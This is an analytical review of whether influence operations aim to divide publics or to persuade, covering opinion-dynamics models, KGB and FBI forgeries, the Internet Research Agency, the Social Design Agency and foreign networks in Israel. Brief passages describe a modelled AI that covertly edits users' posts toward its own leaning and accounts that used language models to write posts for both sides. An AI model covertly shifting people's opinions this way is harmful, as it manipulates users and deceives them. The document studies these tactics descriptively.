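People who compete to win others over can also divide them. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2025) models several users who misstate their opinions to bring their contacts closer to what they really think. None of them wants division, but in simulations on networks from Twitter, Reddit and political blogs, they could raise both polarization and disagreement significantly. (Adding another such user sometimes lowered disagreement, because their efforts offset each other.) Two rival operators who each want to win the public over could therefore divide it, and from outside their accounts might look like a single two-sided operation.

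Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI to the Friedkin–Johnsen model that edits users' posts before others read them, rather than running accounts. Each edit pulls the post slightly toward the AI's leaning, as if everyone had one extra contact whose opinion never changed. In simulations with data from real social networks, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias that the edits would introduce without any social influence. The edits favour one side of the issue, so this is a model of conversion.

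Other researchers replace the averaging rule with language models that write and read posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use this approach to simulate manipulators who push both sides toward more extreme views. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), however, language-model agents tended to drift toward neutral views whatever network connected them.

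The earlier attack models can represent better AI only as a larger budget or more accounts. Even that may overstate AI's effect, because the attacker in Chen and Rácz's model takes over accounts that already have contacts. A newly created persona has no contacts, so in the model it would influence nobody.

### An elite that wants an even split

The attackers in these models want disagreement for its own sake, but *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) describes an elite that wants it as a kind of insurance. The elite chooses between two policies and needs majority support for whichever it prefers. Its preference depends on circumstances, which may change in the next period. It can pay to change the share of the public that supports a policy, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Polarization here means how close public opinion is to a 50–50 split.

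Suppose that getting the policy it wants in a period is worth 1 to the elite, and that shifting support by a share x of the public costs 4x². 80% of the public now supports policy A. The elite wants A today but has an even chance of wanting B tomorrow. If it does nothing now and wants B tomorrow, it will have to reduce support for A to 50%, which costs 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, so the expected cost is 0.18.

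If the elite first lowers support for A to 70%, it pays 0.04 today and another 0.16 tomorrow if it has to switch, for an average total of 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The elite therefore pays to weaken support for a policy it currently favours, because a closely divided public costs less to swing. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split.

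Cheaper persuasion can make the elite start doing this. If shifts cost 20x², the same plan would cost 0.6 on average. The elite would do better to leave opinion alone and accept an even chance of losing 1, an average loss of 0.5.

Kunievsky also argues that when persuasion gets cheaper, the elite makes larger moves toward an even split. But the proof lowers the cost of moving today while holding the value of the elite's future position fixed. Cheaper persuasion also makes tomorrow's switch cheaper, so the elite has less need to prepare for it. In the example these effects cancel, and the elite stops at 70% whether shifts cost 4x² or 16x². Kunievsky's numerical solutions include both effects. In them, lower costs lead the elite to intervene from a wider range of starting points and reach an even split sooner.

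The calculation changes if two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An even split is then risky for the elite in office, because its successor can swing the public just as cheaply. The incumbent may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that the successor won't pay to overturn it, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". If shifting a share x of the public costs 16x², the successor will pay to move at most 25% of the public, so a 75% majority is safe. At 4x² only unanimity is safe, and no majority is safe at lower costs.

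With two elites, cheaper persuasion can at first favour greater agreement, because a majority has to be larger to be safe. Once persuasion is so cheap that no majority is safe, it favours an even split. Kunievsky's long-run results for this case are numerical and cover only selected values, so they don't establish a general rule.

The model uses no data, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that an evenly divided public is easy to sway. That assumption is reasonable if many people are undecided. If the two halves hate each other, even a small shift could be very hard to achieve, and an elite that wanted to keep its options open would have good reason to avoid division. Kunievsky's measure cannot distinguish these cases. It gives the highest score to a friendly town split 50–50 over a new swimming pool, and a lower one to a country where 80% of people hate the other 20%. Kunievsky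 acknowledges that affective polarization is a separate matter.

The argument also fits domestic rulers better than foreign operators, because the elite has to govern with the majority it creates. It could apply to a foreign government that wants to swing another country's decisions one way this year and the other way next. A government that only wants to paralyse its rival does not need that flexibility, and its motive is closer to divide and rule.

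## Archives, court files and leaked plans

Modellers assume that the attackers in these models want disagreement. The best evidence of what real operators wanted is what their staff wrote to each other in orders, proposals, minutes and budgets. Such papers become public only when somebody defects with them, leaks them or seizes them. They show that officials in more than one country have deliberately set people against each other, but that some well-known operations had a different purpose.

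### The KGB's forgeries

Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist at the KGB, the Soviet security service, secretly copied its files by hand for years and took his notes to Britain in 1992. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published the material in *The Mitrokhin Archive* (1999). In their account, the KGB ordered its officers in New York in July 1971 to set off a bomb in "the Negro section of New York", preferably at a Black college, and then to ring Black organisations and blame the Jewish Defense League, a militant Jewish group. The KGB also forged racist pamphlets in the League's name and wrote to Black organisations about supposed attacks by League members.

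The bomb plot, operation PANDORA, seems never to have gone beyond the order. Andrew and Mitrokhin give no sign that anyone placed the bomb, although *Oleg Kalugin* (2019), a post on the blog A Medley of Potpourri, lists the plot among Soviet measures against the United States as though someone had. Trench Art describes another campaign, which tried to use the assassination of Martin Luther King to start a race war, with propaganda in the names of the Ku Klux Klan, Black militants and the Jewish Defense League.

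If these accounts are accurate, the KGB wanted division itself. No candidate or policy stood to gain if Black and Jewish New Yorkers attacked each other. But outsiders can't compare Mitrokhin's notes with the originals, and we know very little about how people reacted to the forgeries.

The Klan letters of 1984 often appear beside these operations, although they had another purpose. Shortly before the Los Angeles Olympics, which the Soviet Union was boycotting, Olympic committees in Asia and Africa received letters in the Klan's name that threatened to shoot or hang their athletes. Sports Illustrated's *The Cold War, the Klan and the Olympics* (2020) describes panic among the recipients. In the CIA's *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984), a memo of 17 July, analysts counted eleven countries and blamed the Soviet Union. The letters contained mistakes that a native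 speaker would not make, they reached the right post office boxes, and none went to the pro-Soviet countries that were already staying away. (The analysts also pointed to a hyphen in "Ku-Klux", which is weaker evidence, since American newspapers used that spelling in the nineteenth century.)

Three weeks later Attorney General William French Smith announced that the government had hard information that the KGB was responsible. By then the count had risen to 20 countries, and in Smith's view none of them had given in (Barbash, 1984, *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB*).

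The CIA reasonably inferred that the Soviet Union wanted to keep Third World athletes away, support its own claim that Los Angeles was unsafe, and discredit the United States. Although the letters exploited American racism, threats mailed to Zimbabwe or Malaysia could do little to make Americans hate each other.

### The FBI's anonymous letters

The FBI used the same method on Americans. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran covert programmes, known together as COINTELPRO, against domestic political groups. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, obtained the internal memos and published long extracts. This is better evidence than Mitrokhin's notes, because the committee had the FBI's own records and could question the officials involved.

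In March 1968 FBI headquarters told its field offices that one goal of its programme against Black nationalists was to prevent militant groups from forming a coalition. This is almost the same form of divide and rule that Acemoglu and his colleagues model. That November, headquarters asked for ideas to exploit a feud between the Black Panther Party and a rival organisation led by Maulana Karenga in California. Headquarters knew that the feud already involved threats of murder. The San Diego office sent the Panthers insulting cartoons that appeared to come from Karenga's group.

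In Chicago, agents proposed an anonymous letter to Jeff Fort, the leader of a street gang called the Blackstone Rangers, warning him that the Panthers planned to have him killed. The agents signed it "A black brother you don't know", a persona they had invented. The Chicago office wrote that the letter might increase the hostility between the two groups and provoke Fort to retaliate against the Panthers' leaders. Headquarters approved it in January 1969.

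Also in January 1969, members of Karenga's group shot and killed two Panthers on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. They killed two more in San Diego that year. The feud began before the FBI got involved. Nobody has shown that a particular letter or cartoon caused a particular death, but the agents knew that people might die and carried on.

COINTELPRO shows that the method isn't limited to Russia or to dictatorships. But it is a poor guide to what foreign personas can do to a whole country, because the FBI had informants inside the groups, knew who already hated whom, and was targeting a few hundred people, some of them armed.

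### The Internet Research Agency

In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the Internet Research Agency (IRA), two related companies and 13 Russians. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, makes allegations that have not been tested at trial, but it quotes internal instructions and gives figures from the agency's budgets. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman whom prosecutors named as the IRA's funder, denied any connection to it for years, then said in 2023 that he had founded and run it.

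The agency registered as a company in July 2013 and worked from an office in St Petersburg. It had hundreds of employees, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. A unit called the "translator project" handled the United States and had more than 80 staff by July 2016. Its staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of American holidays. Supervisors checked that their posts sounded authentic. Two employees toured the United States for three weeks in June 2014 to gather information, after telling the State Department that they were travelling for personal reasons.

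By September 2016 the agency's monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million. This covered the whole of Project Lakhta, whose targets included Russia itself, Ukraine and members of the European Union, according to a later complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice. The figure is often wrongly cited as the cost of interfering in the American election. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, makes the same mistake when it gives over $25 million as the budget for manipulating American politics.

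Saletta, Stearne and Ebbott, in a case study for the University of Melbourne, put the agency's staff at 400 to 600 at any one time. The American project's eighty people would be roughly 13% to 20% of that. If spending was proportional to staff, the project cost roughly $170,000 to $250,000 a month, although advertising and American servers could have pushed it higher.

The phrase "sow discord", which nearly every account of the agency repeats, comes from the prosecutors. The agency's own goal, as they quote it, was to spread distrust of the candidates and of the political system in general, which is different from spreading hostility between groups. The agency came closest to calling for division when it told staff to create "political intensity through supporting radical groups" and through backing dissatisfied users and opposition movements.

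The agency also took sides. In February 2016 its managers told staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and every other candidate except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and in September a reviewer scolded the person running an anti-immigration page for attacking Clinton too rarely. Staff began using the phrase "purple states" after a Texas activist, who thought they were Americans, advised them to concentrate on those states. Their interest in close states suggests that they wanted to influence the election as well as make Americans quarrel.

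#### Houston, 21 May 2016

The agency's clearest attempt to set two groups against each other took place outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Heart of Texas, a Facebook page that promoted Texan independence, called a rally there to "Stop Islamification of Texas" and invited people to bring their guns. United Muslims of America, another page, called a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The indictment names both pages among those the agency controlled.

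Richard Burr, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the rallies, whose organisers were in St Petersburg, at a hearing in November 2017. He said that Heart of Texas had about 250,000 followers and United Muslims of America about 328,000, and that the Russians had spent about $200 to promote the two events. At the rallies, a small group of protesters, some with Confederate flags, and a larger crowd of counter-protesters shouted at each other with police between them.

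No candidate was involved, and it is hard to think of a reason for calling both crowds to the same pavement except to make them confront each other. The episode is about as strong as evidence of intent can be, but it is much weaker evidence of the operation's power. Only dozens of people came, and an anti-Muslim rally at an Islamic centre might well have drawn a counter-protest without the second page. The $200 figure is also misleading because it leaves out the wages of the people who had spent months collecting those followers.

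Saletta and colleagues write that the agency counted offline violence between online groups as a success. They worked from earlier literature and consultations with other academics. Prosecutors, by contrast, describe the agency measuring audience size, likes, comments and reposts.

#### New York, 12 November 2016

Before the election, most of the rallies in the indictment supported Trump. For a set of events in Florida in August, the agency's staff paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. The exception was "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims", held in Washington in July, for which the agency recruited someone to hold a sign on which Clinton appeared to praise sharia law. Anyone who saw the sign was likely to think worse of Clinton and of Muslims, so the rallies favored one side even though they appeared to support both.

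After Trump won, the agency organised rallies both for and against him. It used one of its groups to organise a rally supporting the president-elect in New York on 12 November, and another to organise "Trump is NOT my President" in the same city that day. A week later it held "Charlotte Against Trump" in North Carolina.

These rallies are better evidence of a wish to divide than anything the agency did during the campaign, because there was no longer a vote to influence. Staff may instead have been trying to keep the audiences they had built on the left and the right by giving each what it wanted. Press reports put the anti-Trump march at several thousand people, far more than came to Houston. But people had been protesting in Manhattan in large numbers since the day after the election, and most of them would presumably have marched that Saturday anyway.

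### Backing both sides for other reasons

Remnants of the agency kept working after the indictment. In September 2020 Facebook, acting on a tip from the FBI, removed accounts belonging to PeaceData, a left-wing website that commissioned articles from real freelance journalists who didn't know who was paying them. A month later Reuters exposed NAEBC, short for Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens, a right-wing site that promoted itself on Gab and Parler, two social networks popular with American conservatives. Investigators linked both sites to people connected with the IRA, and neither site had found much of an audience.

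PeaceData attacked Joe Biden from the left while NAEBC supported Trump. Together they look like a typical two-sided operation, but both could also have served to get Trump re-elected. No internal plan for either site has come out, and without one an outsider can't tell whether the operators wanted Americans to hate each other or wanted Biden to lose.

In testimony published on openparliament.ca, John Hultquist, an analyst of state-backed hacking and influence operations, warned Canadian members of Parliament against drawing conclusions from a single operation. He said that many operations have a counterpart aimed at the opposing audience, and that the IRA's remnants had run an operation aimed at the left before one aimed at the right. This affects catalogues like that of Martin and colleagues, because a two-sided operation will look like persuasion if investigators find only half of it.

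The opposite error is to mistake support for rivals for an attempt to divide, and Libya is a probable example. *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* (Grossman, Bush and DiResta, 2019) began with an internal document from the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's private army. The document described 12 Facebook groups aimed at Libyans, some promoting General Khalifa Haftar, who was fighting to take Tripoli, and others promoting Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of the dictator whom rebels overthrew in 2011.

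Grossman and colleagues identified 11 pages, and Facebook confirmed that they were connected. Five praised Haftar, two were nostalgic for the elder Gaddafi and promoted his son, and four posed as regional news services. Most of the pages' managers were in Egypt, and none were in Libya. Some readers grew suspicious, including one who told a pro-Gaddafi page that its author had evidently never lived under Gaddafi.

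The two sets of pages mostly attacked a common enemy, the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, rather than each other's candidate. Grossman and colleagues concluded that Wagner was hedging its bets. The Stanford Internet Observatory's later article *Blurring the lines of media authenticity* adds the possibility that Prigozhin wanted to bring Gaddafi's supporters over to Haftar, which would be an attempt to unite two camps. In Sudan, pages from the same wider effort tended to support whichever government was in power, before and after a coup. Prigozhin had mining rights in Sudan, and this pattern fits a wish to protect them much better than a wish to see the country fall apart.

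### The Social Design Agency's proposals

The fullest set of recent plans comes from the Social Design Agency, a public relations company in Moscow. In September 2024 the US government seized 32 web domains that the company and its partners had used, many of them imitating news outlets such as the Washington Post and *Der Spiegel*. An FBI agent attached company documents to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). They include notes by Ilya Gambashidze, the company's founder, on at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023.

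Five of the projects in the affidavit show how mixed the aims were:

| Project | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Conflict Incitement | Germany and France | Escalate tensions inside countries allied with the United States |
| The Good Old U.S.A. Project | Americans, with specific messages for six swing states | Convince them to spend money on problems at home instead of Ukraine |
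| Guerrilla Media Campaign | Americans on social media | Exploit polarization through eight topics |
| U.S. Social Media Influencers Network | Twitter users in all 50 states | Gain a million followers for invented activists who back one party |
| México no perdona ("Mexico does not forgive") | Mexicans, and through them American voters | Encourage anti-American feeling and influence the 2024 election |

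International Conflict Incitement is the plainest written plan to divide in any of these files. The company proposed to influence real conflicts and "artificially create conflict situations" with fake videos, forged documents, invented quotations, comments and bots. emptywheel's *The Doppelganger Dossier* (2024), a blogger's guide to the exhibits, picks out two of the suggestions, which were to present Germany's far-right AfD party as martyrs and to stir up anger at Emmanuel Macron for raising the retirement age in France. Both exploited existing domestic quarrels, and neither needed personas on more than one side.

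Gambashidze's notes from a January 2023 meeting at the Presidential Administration include a task to list "scenarios for stirring inter-ethnic, religious, racial, and political conflicts" in target countries.

Even so, the company wanted tension in Germany and France as a means of advancing Russian interests abroad. Its other work had more ordinary aims. At a meeting in July 2022, participants agreed that their first task was to discredit the United States, Britain and NATO, and that Germans should come to oppose sanctions. These aims resemble the wedge strategies that Crawford and Wigell describe. The file therefore supports both the claim that Russia wants to divide the West and the claim that it wants the West to abandon Ukraine.

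Much of this work went ahead. The company and its partners built the imitation news sites, bought advertisements and posted comments from invented Germans, French people and Americans. One plan called for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany. But the agent who wrote the affidavit doesn't describe any conflict that the company started. At one of the early meetings, Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior Kremlin official in charge, apparently called the task impossible.

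### Israel in 2026

Recent evidence from Israel includes leaked plans and an outside investigation, which suggest slightly different aims. In October 2026 The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, published an account of Social Design Agency files on Israel. According to the summary in NEWSru.co.il's *The Insider раскрыл подробности российской кампании дезинформации в Израиле* (2026), the campaign began no later than 2023. It mainly spread anti-Ukrainian material and tried to weaken Israelis' trust in the United States, for example with false reports that Hamas had obtained NATO weapons sent to Ukraine. The files also contained instructions for writing comments as invented Israelis who criticised their government for military spending and for prolonging the war. Most of this material seeks to convert Israelis to particular views rather than to divide them.

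Three months earlier, FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts, and the Brandeis Institute had published a report on foreign networks of all kinds. In *Fake Israelis, real danger*, Feuer (2026) describes one of the personas, "Rebecca Elia", a 34-year-old football fan from Tel Aviv who loathed Benjamin Netanyahu and had 45 Facebook friends in common with the journalist. Other personas attacked the left, the ultra-Orthodox, Arabs, the police or the elections committee. Feuer says the purpose was to create chaos, polarization and hatred.

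Yet most of the networks opposed the right-wing government, according to the same report. They also spread despair and distrust of institutions, and encouraged people to emigrate. Ifrah (2026) reports in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn* that FakeReporter believes Iran was behind most of the campaigns. Iran had recently been at war with Netanyahu's government, so it had an obvious reason to want him out, whether or not it also wanted to divide Israelis. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), the country's public auditor, lists deepening existing divisions among the aims of foreign campaigns, along with causing political instability and fear. Without the operators' own papers, these judgments rest on what the accounts posted.

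A message's political direction can be a poor guide to its effect. An account named "Daniel Omer" published a picture of Netanyahu and his wife surrounded by soldiers and wished them the fate of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator whom a firing squad shot with his wife in 1989. FakeReporter thought the account was part of an Iranian operation. Ifrah reports that Netanyahu's supporters shared the post widely as proof that his opponents were inciting violence. The post attacked the government but may have mainly affected the government's supporters, much as the obnoxious cyclists in the first section would mainly affect drivers.

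FakeReporter found that nearly a fifth of the campaigns had spread some information that Israeli media then reported as genuine. That is a fairly high rate of getting noticed, but it doesn't measure whether the campaigns made Israelis dislike one another more.

### What the files leave out

Investigators see only the documents that survive and that somebody chooses to release. After Facebook disclosed the IRA's advertisements in September 2017, one of the IRA's employees, Irina Kaverzina, wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues were covering their tracks. Prosecutors then select from what remains. The affidavit on the Social Design Agency had to establish probable cause for money laundering and trademark offences, and the agent who wrote it says it does not include everything he or she knew. Leakers also choose what to release. Wagner's Libyan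 documents came through the Dossier Centre, which is funded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin. This selection does not make the documents false, but it means that a count of how many mention division would be a poor measure of how often operators aim at it.

A plan may also be better evidence about the client than about the operator. The Social Design Agency was a contractor seeking the Kremlin's approval and money, so a proposal to inflame conflict in France shows what its staff thought officials wanted to buy. Contractors who misjudge their clients lose work, so the proposal is some evidence of what officials did want, though weaker than an order from the official who pays.

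Reports of success deserve the most suspicion. In 1969 the FBI's San Diego office told headquarters that it could not credit any specific action with causing the violence in the city's Black neighbourhoods, but claimed in the same passage that "a substantial amount of the unrest is directly attributable to this program". Headquarters wanted results, and the office's only evidence for the claim was that the unrest had happened.

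Wagner's report from Libya is easier to check. The Interpreter's English translation, *Appendix 2* (2019), gives a weekly reach of more than two million users, in a country of fewer than seven million people. Its sample post, about the Gaddafi years, has 12,595 likes. When Grossman and colleagues looked at what seems to be the same page, a typical post had between 100 and 300, so the sample had at least 40 times as many likes as usual. The pages' follower numbers had also jumped together on at least four occasions, which suggests that some of the followers weren't real.

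The Social Design Agency treated its exposure as an achievement. One internal document listed 15 publications about the operation, by Meta, the Washington Post, *Le Monde* and others, as signs that the operation's effectiveness seriously worried the West. Journalists who exposed the company were therefore helping it win its next contract.

The company also kept dashboards of public opinion in the countries it targeted. According to the FBI agent, it used the trends to measure how well its campaigns were working. With this method, it could credit its campaigns with shifts in opinion that had other causes, such as Germans turning against sanctions because of their gas bills.

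## What the posts themselves show about the aim

Most operators' plans never leak, so investigators usually have to infer an operation's purpose from what its accounts posted. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) has left by far the most material. Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the US Senate Intelligence Committee data on accounts they had traced to the agency, and Twitter published its data in 2018, so researchers can now read millions of the agency's posts. But they have posts only from the accounts that the companies caught, and people with different motives can write the same post.

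### Five kinds of account

Linvill and Warren, in *Troll Factories*, collected tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 by the 3,841 accounts on Twitter's list. They set aside accounts that had not tweeted in that period or had tweeted mainly in languages other than English, read the rest, and sorted 1,133 accounts into five types. When they coded 50 accounts separately as a check, they agreed almost every time.

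| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Trump |
| Left troll | 230 | 405,549 | Race, gender and religion, support for Sanders, attacks on Clinton |
| News feed | 54 | 567,846 | Links to genuine local news |
| Hashtag gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Word games, some with political jokes |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | A false story about poisoned turkeys at Thanksgiving 2015 |

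Only the left and right trolls clearly took sides, and they sent 57% of the tweets. Both also attacked mainstream politicians in their own camp. Right trolls insulted Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, and left trolls attacked Clinton. These attacks could start quarrels within each party as well as between them, but they also fit the agency's order to spare Trump and Sanders, who were both running against their party's establishment.

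The agency shifted its effort between types of troll from day to day. On 6 October 2016, the day before WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman, the trolls tweeted heavily for at least 14 hours, the left trolls more than the right. In the summer of 2017 the right trolls surged while the other types went quiet. If the agency had only wanted the two sides to fight, it would presumably have kept both active. Linvill and Warren don't settle what strategy lay behind these shifts.

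### Two audiences that rarely met

The Senate committee received two outside reports on its data in 2018. In one, *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues found that accounts aimed at liberals and accounts aimed at conservatives had used the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They regard this as proof that the agency played the two sides against one another. The shared address is good evidence that one organisation ran both sets of accounts, but it does not show why, because any office that ran both would leave the same trace.

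The accounts' place in real conversations is better evidence. For *Acting the Part* (2018), Arif, Stewart and Starbird recognised some of the names on Twitter's list and returned to tweets about shootings that they had collected for a study of activists. They kept tweets that mentioned Black Lives Matter or its rival slogans, Blue Lives Matter and All Lives Matter, and mapped who had retweeted whom. Most of the 22,020 accounts fell into two clusters, one on the left and one on the right.

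The left cluster contained 22 IRA accounts and the right cluster contained 7. Two of those on the left, @BleepThePolice and @Crystal1Johnson, were among that cluster's ten most retweeted accounts. The agency's tweets spread within each cluster but very rarely crossed into the other. Arif and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the 22-to-7 split, because Twitter's list was incomplete and more accounts on the right were suspended later. In Linvill and Warren's larger sample, right trolls outnumber left trolls by almost three to one.

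Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, collected 2,057,747 replies to IRA accounts and grouped users who mostly replied to the same ones. Of the ten largest groups, four were right-wing and together contained 47.5% of all the users. A left-wing group contained 16.5%, and a group focused on Black American issues contained 14%. Freelon and Lokot also estimated the politics of a sample of users from the well-known political accounts they followed. On average, people replied to personas from their own side.

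So the agency mostly did what Gallacher and Heerdink describe, entering a like-minded community and attacking outsiders who weren't there to object, rather than staging fights between its own characters. There were exceptions, such as when the right-wing persona @TEN_GOP told another agency persona, @Crystal1Johnson, to wake up and abandon the Democrats on the day before the 2016 election, according to the other Senate report, by DiResta and colleagues.

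Freelon and Lokot found that the tweets that drew the most replies mostly vilified opponents and contained very little about policy or who was ahead in the race. This supports the view that the aim was to divide, but anger attracts replies, so those tweets were probably nastier than the rest. On most of the agency's Facebook pages and Instagram accounts, the majority of posts simply encouraged solidarity within the group. Army of Jesus, a Facebook page that collected about 2.4 million likes, even recommended Christianity in late 2016 as a way to heal the country's divisions.

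### What each side heard about the election

The two Senate reports drew on much the same data but differed in emphasis. Howard and colleagues conclude that all of the messaging was meant to benefit the Republicans, and Trump in particular. DiResta and colleagues write that the operation was only minimally about the candidates. About 6% of tweets, 7% of Facebook posts and 18% of Instagram posts mentioned Trump or Clinton by name.

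DiResta and colleagues also count about 686,000 posts about the election and 6.5 million about other things. The election posts therefore made up just under 10% of the total and drew 25% of the engagement. (The report gives 11% and 33%, apparently because it divides by the posts that were *not* about the election.)

Both conclusions could be largely right, because a post about refugees can help Trump without naming him. But "all" is too strong, because a rumour about poisoned turkeys had no obvious benefit for the Republicans, and the agency's conservative pages rarely mentioned Trump in 2015.

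The posts that did name a candidate were one-sided. DiResta and colleagues count 1,777 Facebook posts that mentioned Clinton and describe them all as negative, although Howard and colleagues found a few in her favour on the agency's main page for Muslim Americans. About 85% of the 1,777 were on pages for conservatives, and those drew 97% of the engagement. Most of the readers presumably disliked Clinton already, so these posts could make them angrier or more likely to vote, but could hardly turn many of them against her.

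Black Americans were the agency's other main audience. Of the 2,855 Facebook and Instagram ads that Howard and colleagues analysed, 1,087 were aimed at people interested in Black politics, culture or identity. On YouTube, 96% of the agency's 1,107 videos were about police brutality and Black Lives Matter. For most of the campaign, the agency posted little about the election on its pages for Black readers. In the last days it told those readers to stay at home or vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate. On 3 November it described not voting as "a way to exercise our rights" on its page Blacktivist. DiResta and colleagues found that on Facebook and Instagram the agency aimed such messages almost exclusively at Black audiences. The messages were apparently meant to lower turnout rather than to divide, although the agency's many posts about police violence could have served both aims.

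Linvill, Boatwright and colleagues (2019), in *THE RUSSIANS ARE HACKING MY BRAIN!*, classified tweets from the month before the election by what each one did. Pacific Standard's *How Russian Trolls Helped Elect Donald Trump* gives the full breakdown of just over 100,000 tweets:

| What the tweet did | Share |
|---|---|
| Camouflage (harmless chatter) | 52.6% |
| Attacked the left | 12% |
| Supported the left | 7.4% |
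| Supported the right | 7% |
| Attacked civil institutions | 7% |
| Attacked the right | 5.4% |
| Attacked the media | 2% |

About 19% of the tweets favoured the right and 13% the left, counting attacks on one side as support for the other. The imbalance was greater between the candidates than between their parties. Right trolls sent 15 times as many tweets supporting Trump as attacking him, while left trolls attacked Clinton nearly as often as they supported her. Linvill and colleagues conclude that the agency tried to divide liberals and conservatives, and that its efforts also "went beyond ideological division to include supporting the candidacy of Donald Trump".

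#### The purpose of harmless posts

More than half of those tweets count as camouflage, a label that assumes they were meant to make the accounts look real. Cirone and Hobbs, in *Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media*, suggest that they may have been meant to distract people. Authoritarian governments sometimes flood social media at home with entertainment to draw attention away from protests, and the agency may have tried the same thing on American liberals.

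Cirone and Hobbs had three people label each of 900 tweets from June to November 2016, half from left trolls and half from right trolls. Between June and September, 54% of the left trolls' tweets were about politics, social justice or race. That share fell to 35% in October and November, as the accounts turned to music and other entertainment. The right trolls' share stayed at about 75%. The labellers agreed only moderately about individual tweets, but a drop of 19 points is too large for chance to explain.

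Explicit calls not to vote were rare on Twitter, perhaps because they would have got accounts suspended. If the agency wanted left-leaning users to stay at home, posting about hip-hop was a safer way to try. It was also a good way to attract followers, and Cirone and Hobbs say they can't tell these motives apart. The burst of left-troll tweets on 6 October falls in the same period, so many of those tweets may have had nothing to do with politics or the stolen emails.

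If the left-wing accounts aimed to distract liberals, they were partly a way to help Trump. A government that only wanted Americans to hate each other would have had no reason to calm one side down a month before the vote.

#### Before and after the vote

Posts from the campaign can't show how much the agency cared about each aim, since angering conservatives would serve both. Its later activity is more informative. In the six months after the election, its Instagram posts rose by 238%, its Facebook posts by 59% and its tweets by 52%. The agency may partly have been protecting Trump, since its right-wing pages spent much of 2017 mocking the investigations into Russian interference. But it also opened a new page for Mexican Americans, Brown Power, which didn't obviously help him.

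The ads also give little sign of an effort to win the Electoral College. Howard and colleagues counted 1,673 instances of an ad targeting a particular place. Of these, 543 (32%) were in the 16 states they class as swing states, which also make up 32% of the 50 states. They think the agency chose places mainly by race, picking cities such as Ferguson and Baltimore, where police killings had led to protests. This is weak evidence about the whole operation, because ads were a small part of it and only 760 of them specified a location.

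Linvill and colleagues concluded that the agency aimed both to help Trump and to sow division, and this record fits that conclusion better than it fits either aim alone. The preference for Trump is clearest in the posts that named candidates. The evidence that the agency aimed to divide comes more from the large majority of posts that didn't, and some of those may have had neither purpose.

### An argument without a candidate

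An aim to divide is easier to look for in an argument where no candidate stands to gain. In *Weaponized Health Communication*, Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues (2018) compared how often ordinary users, bots and Russian trolls tweeted about vaccines between July 2014 and September 2017. The trolls tweeted about vaccines more often than the average user and gave "equal attention to pro- and anti-vaccination arguments" (quoted in DW's *Russian trolls 'promoting discord' over vaccines*).

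By contrast, the review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* reports that spam accounts, which may have been created mainly for marketing, shared antivaccine messages at a higher rate than ordinary users did. If the trolls had wanted clicks, or wanted Americans to refuse vaccines, they would probably have favored antivaccine messages too.

Broniatowski said in an interview carried by KQED that roughly equal numbers of tweets for and against vaccination still skewed the picture of opinion on Twitter. Most Americans support vaccination, so an even split makes a broad consensus look like a dispute. This is close to the attack on common knowledge that Farrell and Schneier describe.

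But most people hardly ever tweet about vaccines, so it doesn't take many tweets to exceed the average user. The trolls may also have brought up vaccines simply because they talked about health a lot. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation* finds that left and right trolls covered topics from weight loss to health insurance, and interprets this too as an attempt to polarize, which seems doubtful for weight loss.

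### Whether China divides while Russia takes sides

Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* argues that Chinese operations support and criticise candidates from both American parties to deepen divisions, while Russian ones often favour one side. Its best example comes from a June 2025 OpenAI report. Accounts that were probably Chinese had used OpenAI's models to write posts both for and against the Trump administration's closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency.

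The contrast describes the IRA poorly, since it favoured one candidate but ran accounts on both sides for years. It fits some later Russian plans better, such as the Social Design Agency's proposed network of invented activists who would all back one party. Yet in 2020 the IRA's remnants were behind both a left-wing and a right-wing website.

The claim about China also needs qualifying. The accounts that argued about USAID also attacked an anti-Communist Taiwanese video game and a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment. Those posts defended China's interests and had little to do with dividing Americans. Criticising both parties' candidates does not prove a wish to divide either, because an operator who attacked every politician in favour of arming Taiwan would attack both Republicans and Democrats.

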